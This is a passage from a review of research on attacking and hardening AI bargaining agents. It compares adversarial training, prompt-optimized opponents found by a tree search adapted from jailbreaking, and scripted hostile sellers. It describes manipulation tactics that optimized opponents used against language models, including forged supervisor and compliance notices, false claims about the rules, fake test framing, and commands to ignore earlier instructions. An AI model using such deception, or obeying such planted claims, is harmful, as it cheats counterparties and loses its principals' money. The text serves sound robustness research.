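$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\bigl[S_{\text{attacker}}(\theta,\phi)-S_{\text{target}}(\theta,\phi)\bigr].$$

The inner part finds the attacker with the largest lead over a given target, and the outer part looks for the target that keeps this lead as small as possible. Cheng and colleagues approximated this by alternately updating the target by reinforcement learning and updating the attacker to counter it, until training settled. Researchers later applied the same idea to Go programs.

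Only the reinforcement-learning attacker took part in the training. The table gives each attacker's lead and the target's own score before and after it.

| Opponent | Lead over original agent | Lead over hardened agent | Target's score, before | Target's score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, no attack | 0.05 | −0.13 | 5.00 | 6.64 |
| Replayed sentences | −1.19 | −2.66 | 6.84 | 7.59 |
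| Trained attacker | 2.32 | −1.80 | 4.79 | 7.51 |
| Preemptive | 0.77 | −1.77 | 6.01 | 7.41 |
| Reactive | 4.95 | 4.52 | 3.77 | 4.31 |
| Combined, with waiting | 5.78 | 3.98 | 2.95 | 4.07 |
| Combined, with replay | 5.70 | 3.93 | 2.92 | 4.13 |

The hardened agent did better against every attack, and the training did not hurt its performance in ordinary play. With the original agent as its opponent, the agreement rate rose from 76% to 92% and both sides scored more. These gains may not carry over to negotiations with people. Cheng and colleagues did not test the hardened agent with people, and the gains that Lewis and colleagues measured against a fixed partner disappeared when they did.

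Cheng and colleagues put the average improvement at 1.5 points. The leads in the table fall by about 2.0 points on average over the six attacks, or 1.6 excluding the trained attacker, whose type the agent had practiced against. The drops vary widely, from 4.12 points for the trained attacker to 0.43 for the reactive one.

The best attack on the original agent outscored it by 5.78 points, and the best attack on the hardened agent outscored it by 4.52, so hardening reduced the lead of an adversary who can choose among the attacks by 1.26 points. Hardening did not help against an attacker who cares only about its own score, since the reactive attacker scored 8.72 points against the original agent and 8.83 against the hardened one.

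Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the attacker against the finished agent. The attacker kept learning during the alternation, but the −1.80 could come from the original trained attacker, the last one in the training, or a new one. If it was the original, the test used a fixed opponent. If it was the last one, that attacker had trained against an agent that kept changing, and it may never have fully adapted to the final version.

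After the hardening, the trained attacker still outscored the agent in 63% of conversations, down only slightly from 69%, yet it trailed by 1.80 points on average. Scores are whole numbers, so it won each of those conversations by at least one point. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, it must have trailed by an average of about 6.5 points or more in the others. The hardened agent would then have scored lower in most conversations but made up for it by winning a minority of them by large margins.

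The white-box results are easier to interpret because these attackers calculate their sentences from the weights of whichever agent they face, so they adapted to the hardened agent automatically. Against the reactive attacker, the agent still scored 4.31 to the attacker's 8.83. Even this may understate the remaining weakness. The combined attackers could also use the reactive attack but did worse than the reactive attacker alone, so their rules for choosing among attacks were evidently not the best possible. However, attackers may not have access to a deployed negotiator's weights, so the black-box figure would matter more in practice, and its origin is unclear.

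### A later study with newly trained opponents

A more recent study, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), used language models and did train new opponents after the hardening. It introduces a bargaining game in which two players repeatedly divide some coins. In each round, the players' private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine whose coins are worth 10 each and whose are worth 1. The players exchange messages about their hands and then submit their claims simultaneously. If the claims exceed the supply, the game scales them down in proportion, so it has no failed deals either.

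Piche and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to outperform the larger one. One of its tricks was to claim that it deserved the coins because scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result, but they ran that experiment only once.

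They then trained the same small model to be harder to exploit with a method called Advantage Alignment. It adjusts the usual reinforcement-learning update so that the agent learns to help its partner after rounds that went well for the agent and to withhold help after rounds that went badly. The resulting agents mostly shared the coins efficiently, made large claims against a greedy partner, and went back to sharing once the partner did.

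Piche and colleagues froze these agents and, in eight runs, trained new opponents to earn as much as possible from them. The opponents found no way to exploit the agents and learned to cooperate, because the agents retaliated against greed and sharing earned more. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the −1.80 in the 2019 study, because each opponent had all of its training to look for a weakness in a finished agent.

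The protection was still incomplete. Against greedy agents trained separately, the hardened agents scored 26.2 per round to their opponents' 30.0. Two of the eight hardening runs produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried the method with the same settings on another model family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down. Reciprocity also depends on meeting the same partner again, so it would give a seller little protection against a one-time buyer. The new opponents all came from one learning method, and none used the word-by-word white-box search that had done the most damage in 2019. Piche and colleagues describe their evidence as empirical and claim no worst-case guarantee.

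## Six language models against opponents optimized for profit

Cheng and colleagues and Piche and colleagues built their strongest bargaining opponents by training small models or reading their weights. With current language models, an attacker can instead rewrite the opponent's instructions, and needs no access to the target except to bargain with it. Wang and colleagues did this in the study that introduced the H100 game. Their targets were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B and four models from Chinese companies: Qwen3-32B, Kimi-K2, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-4.6. All but GPT-5.2 have downloadable weights. Each target played four games against an ordinary opponent, then against one optimized to profit from that target. Finally, the researchers added rules to the target's prompt and ran the optimized opponent again.

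### The games and what counts as a loss

In the ultimatum game, two agents divide 100 units. The attacker proposes a division, and the target accepts or rejects it. Both have a reservation value of 30, so an agreement creates a surplus of 100 − 60 = 40. An even division gives each side 20 of that surplus.

If the attacker's offer is final, game theory predicts a poor result for the target. Any share above 30 is better for the target than rejection, so a target that cares only about its own payoff should accept 31, which leaves the attacker with a surplus of 39. The two surpluses add up to 40 in every agreement. An attacker who earns almost 40 may therefore simply have bargained hard, but an attacker can earn more than 40 only if the target accepts less than 30, which is worse for the target than refusing.

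The H100 game has the same total. The attacker is the buyer, and if it earns more than 40, the seller has sold below cost.

In a third game, which economists call a provision-point game, the agents pay for a shared project. The project is worth 70 to each agent and goes ahead if their contributions reach 100. If each pays 50, each gains 20. If an attacker pays less than 30 and the target covers the rest, the attacker gains more than 40 and the target loses money.

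The fourth game is an auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder, in which the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. A target that loses the auction gets zero, so the attacker can profit without giving the target a negative payoff. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for auctions in which the attacker gained 25 or more by winning the item for 5 or less.

### How the search finds an opponent

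The search method is adapted from TAP, which *Tree of Attacks* (2023) introduced for jailbreaking. In TAP, one language model writes attacks and another evaluates them. The branching factor is the number of variants written for each prompt, the width is the number of prompts kept after a round, and the depth is the maximum number of rounds. PAIR, an older method, is the special case where each prompt gets one variant and nothing is discarded. In the TAP experiments, branching raised the success rate, and discarding weak prompts reduced the number of queries.

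Wang and colleagues ranked prompts by profit instead of having a language model judge them. A judge has to recognize that a message is harmful, but profit directly measures whether the message worked, even if nobody would have called it an attack.

The search begins with the ordinary opponent's prompt, which gives the rules, the opponent's role and private value, and the format for its final action. It also tells the opponent to maximize its own payoff and reminds it that it doesn't have to reveal private information. Variants of this prompt change how the opponent talks but not the action format. The opponent's model is always GPT-5.2, so differences between targets don't come from the choice of opponent model.

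With a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 5, a search that starts from one prompt produces 3 candidates in the first round, 9 in the second and 12 in each of the last three, or 48 in total. Even with 20 conversations per candidate, the search would need fewer than 1,000, none longer than ten turns. A firm that buys from AI sellers every day could collect that many through its normal business, although a seller that noticed the repeated attempts could cut it off. An attacker that ran a larger search might do more damage than the study found.

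### Losing deals in the ultimatum game

The ordinary opponent averaged a surplus of about 20 to 22 against the six targets, so the divisions were nearly even. A developer who ran only this test would have seen no reason to worry about any of the models and little difference between them.

After the search, the opponent averaged between about 39 and 65, and all six targets averaged below zero. A target gets zero when it rejects an offer, so its average can be negative only if it accepted some divisions that left it with less than 30. This is true even where the opponent averaged slightly less than 40, because conversations that end without a deal also lower the opponent's average.

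GPT-OSS-120B did worst, averaging −25, which is what it would have earned by accepting 5 of the 100 units every time. Qwen3-32B averaged −24.45, while Kimi-K2 lost only 2.40 on average. GPT-5.2 averaged −13.10 against a GPT-5.2 opponent with different instructions.

Some of the conversations suggest that a target accepted 5 units when refusal was worth 30 because it believed a false claim, not because its arithmetic was bad. In one, the opponent claimed that the display had swapped the two shares, so the share marked as the opponent's would really go to the target. In another, the opponent gave a false formula for surplus, under which a smaller share was worth more. A target that believed either claim and then calculated correctly would have accepted the offer. However, the target's prompt contained the real rules, so it had the information to reject the claim.

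### The other three games

The table gives the opponent's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Auction | H100 trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 → 29.15 | 29.10 → 60.26 | 14.50 → 70.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.00 → 45.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.50 | 17.25 → 39.00 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 → 27.60 | 24.80 → 45.25 | 16.00 → 37.75 |
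| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.50 | 19.75 → 30.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 → 16.80 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.50 → 31.30 |

In the H100 trade, the optimized buyer averaged more than 40 against five of the six sellers, although the excess over 40 against Kimi-K2 was within the margin of error. If every conversation ended in a sale, GPT-OSS-120B's average price was about 20, half its cost, and GPT-5.2's was about 43, which still earned it a small profit.

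In the shared project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in every conversation for something worth 70 to it, and the opponent paid nothing. Qwen3-32B was the only other model that gave the opponent an average above 40.

The auction figures need to be read differently, because when the opponent wins an item worth 30 for 1, the target gets zero, the same as if it had not bid. It still missed an easy profit, since a bid of 2 would have won. The auctioneer also loses, because it sells the item for almost nothing.

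A model's result against the ordinary opponent was a poor predictor of its result against the optimized one. In the shared project, a company choosing by score against the ordinary opponent would have picked GPT-OSS-120B, which gave that opponent the least of any model but gave the optimized opponent the most. In the auction, Kimi-K2 gave the ordinary opponent the least but ranked third from the bottom against the optimized one, while Qwen3-32B rose from last to second. The ranking stayed nearly the same only in the H100 trade, where GPT-OSS-120B was the weakest and GPT-5.2 the strongest against both opponents. Some of the differences against the ordinary opponent are small enough to be chance.

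### What the optimized opponents did

To describe the tactics, Wang and colleagues collected the opponents' messages with the surrounding conversation, grouped those with similar wording and had a language model label the groups. They list 21 types of tactic across the four games.

In many of the messages, the opponent impersonated an authority. In the auction, for example, one posed as a supervisor and announced that only bids from 0 to 3 were valid. In the H100 trade, one posed as a marketplace compliance office and gave an approved price range that was below the seller's cost. Other opponents claimed that the conversation was a test that rewarded quick acceptance, and that the target would lower its score by continuing to bargain.

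Some opponents lied about their intentions or their limits. One bidder suggested that both sides keep their bids near 15 and then bid 20. In the shared project, an opponent said it had only 20 to contribute and later came up with another 20. Others used pressure tactics familiar from human sales, such as very low opening offers, expiring alternatives and a short menu of prices that all favored the opponent. A few types of opponent were honest or nearly so, including one that simply proposed splitting the money evenly.

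Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponents did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injection, and that many of their messages would look harmless in an ordinary security test. Their list of 21 message types only partly supports this. Going by the descriptions, about half of the types involve a forged official notice or a command presented as one, and several tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. Some of these types may be rare, so the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the profits. The total of 21 also means little in itself, because the messages were grouped using a two-dimensional map of word frequencies, which can separate similar messages or merge different ones.

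The distinction matters for defense because a seller's software can label outside text as untrusted, and a company can treat a forged compliance notice as fraud, but neither helps against a buyer who opens low and asks for one more small concession. Still, forged notices are probably the more likely cause of the worst deals. A patient haggler can bring a seller down to 41, but the seller has little reason to go below 40 unless it is acting on false information about the game or its own instructions.

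### Rules distilled from the worst conversations

Wang and colleagues hardened the targets without changing the models' weights. For three of the games, they selected conversations that left the target with a negative surplus. For the auction, they selected conversations in which the opponent gained at least 25. They gave these transcripts to the target model, had it summarize its recurring mistakes in a short list of notes, and put the notes at the start of its original prompt.

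They then ran the hardened target against the opponent that had produced the transcripts. The table shows the target's average surplus in the ultimatum game. The last column shows how much of the loss, measured from an even split worth 20, the rules recovered.

| Target | Under attack | After hardening | Improvement | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 | 32.00 | 71% |
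| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 | 29.45 | 66% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 | 19.40 | 51% |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 | 19.35 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 | 22.40 | 68% |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 | 8.10 | 36% |

All six targets went from an average loss to an average gain. In the H100 trade and the shared project, the average surplus also became positive. In the auction, the opponent no longer gained 25 or more in any conversation. This measure is coarse, since a fall from 26 to 24 would satisfy it.

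The hardened targets still earned much less than the roughly 20 that an even split would bring. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable. If an opponent's instructions never let it offer more than 35, a target can earn at most 5 from it, and accepting is the right decision. But a target that rejected the offer in three conversations out of four and got an even split in the fourth would also average 5, so the average doesn't distinguish between these two very different negotiators.

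Much of the improvement could also have come from a fixed limit in ordinary code. Rejecting any share below 30 would have raised each target's average to at least zero, which accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement for four of the six models. Prompt rules are worth adding only if they do better than this limit. Here they did, by 1.55 to 9.30 units, against an opponent whose tactics the rules described. They would be more useful where a company cannot express its lowest acceptable terms as a number.

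Both conditions in the comparison used the optimized opponent, one with the rules and one without. The study therefore did not measure whether the rules hurt the seller's results in ordinary bargaining, where a more suspicious seller might reject good offers. It also did not test general advice written by someone who had not seen the transcripts. The original prompts were minimal, so a plain reminder never to accept less than 30 might have recovered much of the loss without any red-teaming.

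### The same attacker and a re-optimized one

The opponent in the second test was GPT-5.2 with an optimized prompt, so it could react to the target and change its wording during a conversation. That makes the test harder than replaying old sentences, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2019. But the researchers did not revise the prompt after adding the rules, so the opponent was still fixed.

The results are evidence that the rules protect a target against the tactics they were derived from, but they don't show how the target would do in the worst case. GPT-OSS-120B's worst-case surplus was −25 or lower before the hardening, and it could still be that low. Similarly, Gemini 2.5's training stopped most of the old injections but not the strongest new ones.

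Wang and colleagues sum up the hardening in two nearly identical paragraphs. They call the targets materially more robust in the first, and specify only in the second that the improvement is against the original fixed attacker, which is the claim their data support.

In a sentence on future work, the researchers report preliminary evidence that the hardened targets still perform strongly against newly optimized opponents in most settings. They add that a minority of cases need further rounds of training, which means some of the new attackers still succeeded. They give no table, definition of "strongly" or list of the settings. Six models and four games make 24 combinations, so a minority could be anywhere from one to eleven failures. A full retest would need only the same 48 candidates per combination as the original search, which makes the missing table the study's most serious gap.

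Work on related defenses gives some idea of what such a table might show, though the results differ. One modest step is to test a model against an opponent it did not train with. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained two small models against a Qwen opponent to protect their principals' interests, then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the improvement carried over, although the reduction in leaked information was about 5.9 percentage points smaller than against Qwen. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still a fixed opponent, however, because nobody had optimized it against these models.

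*CoER* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, includes the kind of retest that the bargaining study lacks. It trained attackers and a defender together, then froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker had little success. However, it started from a version that had developed alongside the defender. An attacker trained from scratch, or by another method, might have found an attack that neither side had encountered.

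In *CHASE* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, the attacker and the defender took turns for three rounds. The attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successes became less useful, as its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much harmful help an answer contains, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Looking only at the success rate would suggest that hardening had failed. The defender's average against five attack methods that the researchers had held back for testing also improved, from 0.272 to 0.115 (lower is safer).

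Wang and colleagues propose a similar cycle for negotiators, in which the developer improves the agent, searches for a new attacker and measures the losses again. OpenAI built GPT-Red with a much larger version of this cycle, training it against a varied population of defenders.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

After each search, the winning opponent played 20 new conversations, which is enough to establish a change of 20 or 30 units but too few to rule out rare disasters. A hardened target that still accepts a ruinous deal in 5% of conversations has a 36% chance of getting through all 20 without one.

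The table of results also mislabels its 95% intervals for the auction, the H100 trade and the shared project. It presents them as intervals for the increase in the opponent's surplus, but they are centered on the surplus after the search. Against GPT-OSS-120B in the H100 trade, the increase is 31.15, but the interval runs from 56.82 to 63.69, centered on the final surplus of 60.26. The interval for the increase should be wider, because the average surplus before the search also has sampling error.

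This hardly matters for an increase of 31, but it matters more for Qwen3-32B in the auction, where the opponent's surplus rose from 14.49 to 20.49 and the lower end of the interval is 15.19. The reported p-value for that increase is 0.023, the highest of the eighteen in the three games.

The intervals for the hardening results are centered correctly, but the one for Qwen3-32B runs from 29.45 to 29.45, as if every conversation had produced the same improvement. If the agents offered only whole units, the conversations can't all have given a surplus of −24.45, so the results varied and the interval is probably wrong. The large effects would remain after a correction, but their extremely small p-values shouldn't increase confidence in them.

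Using one opponent model for every search kept the comparison fair, but another model might have found other weaknesses or refused to write some of the forged notices. The targets are also no longer the newest models. OpenAI has released several since GPT-5.2. Resistance to prompt injection has improved since then, and that improvement may carry over to forged notices in bargaining, though nobody has shown that it does.

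The games are simple enough for a program to calculate the exact loss, but that simplicity also favors the attacker, because the target meets a stranger, has nobody to consult and cannot check claims against a record. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market in which traders can consult a public ledger of past behavior. The researchers rewrote a saboteur's prompt six times, learning from each failure. Early versions did little harm because honest traders trusted the ledger over rumors, and the most effective attack reduced the honest traders' payoff by 13.3%. That loss is much smaller than the losses in the ultimatum game. But the researchers tried only six rewrites, compared with 48 candidates, and the saboteur was trying to hurt a whole market rather than win a single deal, so the difference can't be credited to the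 ledger alone.

The ICLR 2026 website lists the study with the same abstract, but no independent team appears to have repeated it. The testing company Promptfoo includes the findings in its vulnerability catalogue, under *Profit-Driven Agent Exploitation*, and classes them as reported by the paper, with no documented reproduction.

The closest independent evidence comes from *Used Car Salesbots?*, which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a seller against an untrained copy of itself. The reward was the seller's share of the surplus, with no reference to deception. The buyer and seller submitted offers simultaneously and traded at the midpoint if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. With one of two training methods, the average price rose above the most the item was worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money by trading. A language model judge also rated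 the trained sellers up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4.

That experiment used a different attack on a weaker target. It changed the seller's weights instead of its prompt, told the seller the buyer's limit, and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Yet optimizing for profit alone again led an unprepared counterpart into deals worse than no deal. Without that optimization, buyers took similar shares of the surplus in the same study and in the H100 trade. When two untrained copies of GPT-5.2 bargained without knowing each other's limits in the study, the buyer took 49%. In the H100 trade, the ordinary buyer took about 45% from GPT-5.2, and the optimized buyer took about 92%.

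## A trained buyer tested against three scripted hostile sellers

Developers of AI negotiators often write a few difficult opponents by hand and report the negotiator's score against each. They seldom search for an opponent as Wang and colleagues did. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used handwritten opponents and published enough detail for others to check the results. They trained a mid-sized language model to buy products cheaply, then tested it against three sellers, who begged, insulted it or refused to yield. The trained buyer earned more than every other model tested against all three sellers, and Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it as resilient to hostile sellers.

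### How the buyer learned to bargain

The buyer has a private budget $B$ and the seller has a private cost $C$. If they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

When the budget exceeds the cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the total surplus. Buying at the seller's cost earns 1, while paying the whole budget or failing to agree earns 0. For some products the cost exceeds the budget, so any deal would bring a negative reward and the buyer does best to leave. If the buyer offers more than its budget or writes its move in the wrong format, a program ends the conversation with a reward of −1. A buyer's average reward can therefore be negative because of these penalties, even if it never overpaid.

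The buyer and the seller started as copies of the same model, Qwen3-30B, and only the buyer learned. Over 60 training steps, it bargained about 30,700 times for 802 products from Amazon price records. Liu and colleagues kept the seller constant to isolate the buyer's adaptation. They also used a program to block any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so the buyer could not gain by persuading the seller to sell at a loss, as the optimized buyers did in the H100 trade. Each conversation lasted at most six rounds, and the buyer spoke first in each round. The buyer's sixth offer was therefore final, which favored the buyer because the seller could only accept it or get nothing.

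Early in training, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, so low that for a while the seller often walked away. The buyer then opened a little higher, and later went lower again while still closing about 90% of deals. Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion. But how low a buyer can go before the talks fail depends on the seller, and this buyer had tens of thousands of conversations to find out what one particular seller would tolerate.

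In one of the paper's examples, a buyer with a budget of $56 negotiated for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. The trained one opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, and two offers later the buyer got the cologne for $30, a reward of 0.79. The buyer had said it could go no higher, although it had $26 left. The seller knew nothing about this buyer and had named its eventual price in its first message. The bluff worked on it, but a seller that had studied the buyer would know to hold out for more.

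### The three hostile sellers

To test robustness, Liu and colleagues created three hostile sellers by adding a short paragraph to the seller's prompt, in a slot they had left empty during training. The begging seller pleads at every turn in a sad and desperate tone. The insulting seller is rude and threatening. The unyielding seller praises its own position and refuses almost every offer. All three run on the same model as the training seller. The buyers bargained for 128 products that were not in the training set, usually four times each. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 played the seller with the ordinary prompt.

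The table compares the trained buyer with the untrained model and with GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, the strongest of the other buyers.

| Seller | Reward, trained | Reward, untrained | Reward, GPT-5.4 | Deals, trained | Deals, untrained | Deals, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 | 92% | 73% | 92% |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 | 77% | 59% | 89% |
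| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 or 0.227 | 73% | 35% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 or 0.026 | 40% | 1% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 | 75% | 61% | 91% |

The trained buyer offered more than its budget in 0.2% of its conversations with the begging and insulting sellers and in 1.2% with the unyielding one. The untrained model did so in 8% of conversations with the begging seller, 19% with the insulting one and 37% with the unyielding one, and GPT-5.4 never did.

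Two cells show two rewards for GPT-5.4 because the paper reports lower figures in its main text than in its appendix. The two figures for the insulting seller differ by 0.10, nearly five times the standard error in the appendix, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Judging by the standard errors, the appendix figures for these two sellers are based on 256 conversations instead of 512, so they may come from a separate run.

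The discrepancy affects the paper's main comparisons. Liu and colleagues write that the trained buyer captured more than eight times as much surplus as GPT-5.4 from the unyielding seller, and more than three times as much from the insulting one. With the appendix figures, the ratios are about four and two. They also write that the trained buyer more than doubled the strongest rivals' surplus against the begging seller. That claim fits neither set of figures, since 0.699 is only 1.7 times 0.419.

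The paper defines the measure behind these ratios as the buyer's average share of the surplus in completed deals, but that definition can't be right for the trained buyer's results against the hostile sellers. Against the begging seller, 77% of conversations ended in a deal. With an average share of 0.699, the reward would be at most 0.54, but the paper reports 0.695. The rewards are safer to compare, and the trained buyer has the highest reward whichever figures are correct for GPT-5.4.

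### How much of the training carried over

Training raised the model's reward by 0.75 against the ordinary seller, 0.71 against the begging one, 0.66 against the insulting one and 0.49 against the unyielding one. The buyer had not faced any of the three hostile sellers before, so most of what it learned carried over. But against the unyielding seller, nearly three quarters of the gain came from no longer making offers above the budget, and a limit in ordinary code would also have prevented those offers.

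The test with GPT-5.4 as the seller is further evidence of transfer. The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by slightly more than half, so this seller was harder to bargain with.

It is less clear that the trained buyer withstands hostility itself better than other models do. Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' low rewards against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 was a similarly mediocre buyer when the seller didn't beg. It earned 0.380 from the seller that begged and 0.402 from the one that didn't, a difference within sampling error.

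The seller's average share of the surplus is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's average share, with failed talks counted as zero. Against the trained buyer, the ordinary seller earned about 15% of the available surplus. Begging cut this to 7%, insults raised it to 23%, and refusing to yield raised it to 27%. A seller with an attack budget of four could have tried all four prompts, kept the most profitable one, and nearly doubled its earnings. GPT-5.4 earned 34% as the seller with no hostile instructions.

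The unyielding seller failed to sell in 60% of its conversations but kept about two thirds of the surplus in the rest. A search for a more profitable seller might well start with a variant that is just as stubborn for five rounds and then closes the deal. Liu and colleagues did not run such a search, so 0.117 is only an upper limit on the buyer's worst-case reward.

The three prompts also cover little of what a seller might write. None includes instructions to invent rules or pose as an authority, as some of Wang and colleagues' optimized opponents did, and each gives the seller a single mood throughout. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes a search for rules for when a negotiator should switch emotions, scored by results against the target models. The evolved rules beat a single fixed emotion on success rate, buyer savings and speed. A seller that learns when to plead may likewise do better than one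 that pleads at every turn.

### The case for fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues could rank sixteen buyers because all of them faced the same sellers. If they had searched for a new seller for each buyer, a low score could have meant a weak buyer or a lucky search. A high score would have been just as ambiguous, as were the failed searches against some of Gemini's defenses. A fixed seller that runs on downloadable weights also stays available, so another team can repeat the test years later and add new buyers to the ranking.

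Zhang and colleagues object to using language models as opponents, even fixed ones, because nobody has specified such an opponent's preferences or habits. When a negotiator does badly against one, a researcher can't tell whether the negotiator bargained poorly or met a difficult opponent, or at which step it went wrong. The counterpart in TERMS-Bench therefore follows equations, and its random draws are the same for every model tested.

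In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) tested a simple pricing method that raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from half its budget to all of it. Talks with a patient Gemini seller dragged on until they failed, while talks with an impatient DeepSeek seller failed because the seller left early. The deal rate was low in both cases, so it would not have been enough to tell these opposite causes apart.

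Because Zhang and colleagues control the counterpart, they can change one thing at a time. Two of their counterparts, named Candid and Taciturn, follow identical pricing rules, but only Candid's messages reflect its real stance. A second pair, whose prices react more to the negotiator's moves, differs in the same way. All thirteen models earned less when the messages were informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available surplus, even though the information should have helped them. The drop was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine models. Zhang and colleagues infer that warm messages lead models to concede too much. A search for the most damaging opponent would not have isolated this effect, because such a search changes wording, timing and prices together.

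Researchers can also calculate a near-optimal strategy against a fully specified counterpart. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with this reference, then told the models the counterpart's hidden characteristics and measured the remaining shortfall. GPT-4o-mini barely improved, so its problem was using information rather than lacking it. Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the reference once it had the information. The two models need different fixes, which a developer could not identify from a single score against a strong attacker.

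Fixed tests are also easy to set up, since a one-paragraph prompt creates a new seller. And many real counterparts don't optimize anything. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses automated systems to negotiate binding contracts with thousands of its smaller suppliers. A supplier that renews one contract a year has little chance to experiment. A company that deals mostly with such suppliers needs to know how its negotiator does on average against ordinary people and software, and it may never face a worst case that takes a thousand practice conversations to find.

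### Which claims need an adaptive attacker

These arguments justify running fixed tests, but not every conclusion that people draw from them. Liu and colleagues' test gives the strongest support to the claim that the trained buyer earns more from these sellers than the other models do. Because only one paragraph of the prompt changed, the test also supports the claim that this seller's insults caused the trained buyer's reward to fall by about a third.

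Testing against unseen opponents is also the right way to find out whether training carries over, and sometimes it doesn't. Oh and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, as a buyer on negotiations that people had judged to be good. These negotiations had GPT and Gemini models as sellers and took place in a market that allowed deception. They then tested the buyer in nine kinds of market against a DeepSeek seller that was not used in training. Their score, called MERIT, combines the buyer's share of the surplus, how far it moved the seller from the opening price, and how closely the purchase matched the buyer's preferences. In markets with several products, the score rose from 0.986 to 1.459. With a single product, where only price matters, it barely changed, from 1.325 to 1.332. Bergemann and colleagues also found partial transfer. Imitation training made their models'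 share of the surplus more even between cheap and expensive items, and this carried over to opponents that the models had not trained with.

None of these opponents was looking for weaknesses in the trained buyer. DeepSeek and the buyer had never faced each other before. Transfer to a new opponent shows that a negotiator has not merely memorized its practice partner, but it doesn't show how the negotiator would perform once the new opponent has had several hundred conversations to learn from.

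A poor result against a fixed opponent is much more informative about robustness than a good one. If a begging seller could push the buyer over its budget in half of their conversations, we could call the buyer unsafe without searching further. The untrained model similarly offered too much in 37% of its conversations with a seller that only kept saying no. Fixed tests are therefore useful for rejecting weak negotiators before anyone spends money on attacking them.

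Controlling the counterpart also limits what a researcher can learn, because the test can isolate only the causes it includes. TERMS-Bench gives the language model that writes the counterpart's messages no incentive to invent a compliance notice, and the benchmark would not reward or build on one that appeared. Zhang and colleagues say they aim for diagnostic control, not absolute realism. When they replaced their artificial prices with data from Amazon, the ranking of eleven models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). But the counterpart's rules were the same in both versions, and rankings were less stable when Wang and colleagues optimized the opponent.

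A developer with the budget to test a buyer against the three hostile sellers can also pay for a small search, so the objection about cost is weaker than it looks. Testing one buyer against those sellers, four times on each of 128 products, takes 1,536 conversations, which is more than a search like the one by Wang and colleagues would need. The objection still has force for attacks that require training a new attacker's weights, which costs much more.

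Whether suppliers look for tactics that beat the negotiator depends on the market and may change over time. The negotiator's average result against ordinary suppliers in tests predicts a company's results only if the test opponents resemble the company's suppliers, in about the right proportions, and those suppliers keep behaving the same way. One supplier may bargain too rarely to learn anything, but thousands of suppliers face the same system. If they share what works, the company's average result will fall even though its negotiator hasn't changed.

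Claims about what a negotiator can withstand need to be tested with an adaptive attacker. "Resistant to manipulation" and "safe with hostile sellers" are such claims, because they cover sellers that nobody has written yet. So is the claim that one model is safer than another in a market where the other side has money at stake and can try again. Liu and colleagues mostly describe their results more narrowly, as effectiveness against hostile personas, but at one point they suggest that reinforcement learning helps agents hold to their economic goals against "hostile or manipulative opponents" in general. In their later study of multi-buyer markets, they trained a seller by the same method and report that its strategies generalize robustly to unseen bargaining styles and budgets. Unseen buyers are a suitable test of that claim if "robustly" isn't meant to cover buyers who have practiced on this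 seller.

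## Wider pools of opponents: generated tactics and tournaments

Researchers can improve on a test with three hostile sellers, like the one by Liu and colleagues, by using far more opponents. Researchers at Microsoft had a language model generate tens of thousands of bargaining tactics, and a group at MIT had people around the world write agents that bargained with one another. Pools like these can expose weaknesses that a handful of scripts would miss. But nobody optimized these tactics or agents against a particular negotiator, so each negotiator still faced fixed opponents.

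### Thirty thousand tactics from Wikipedia

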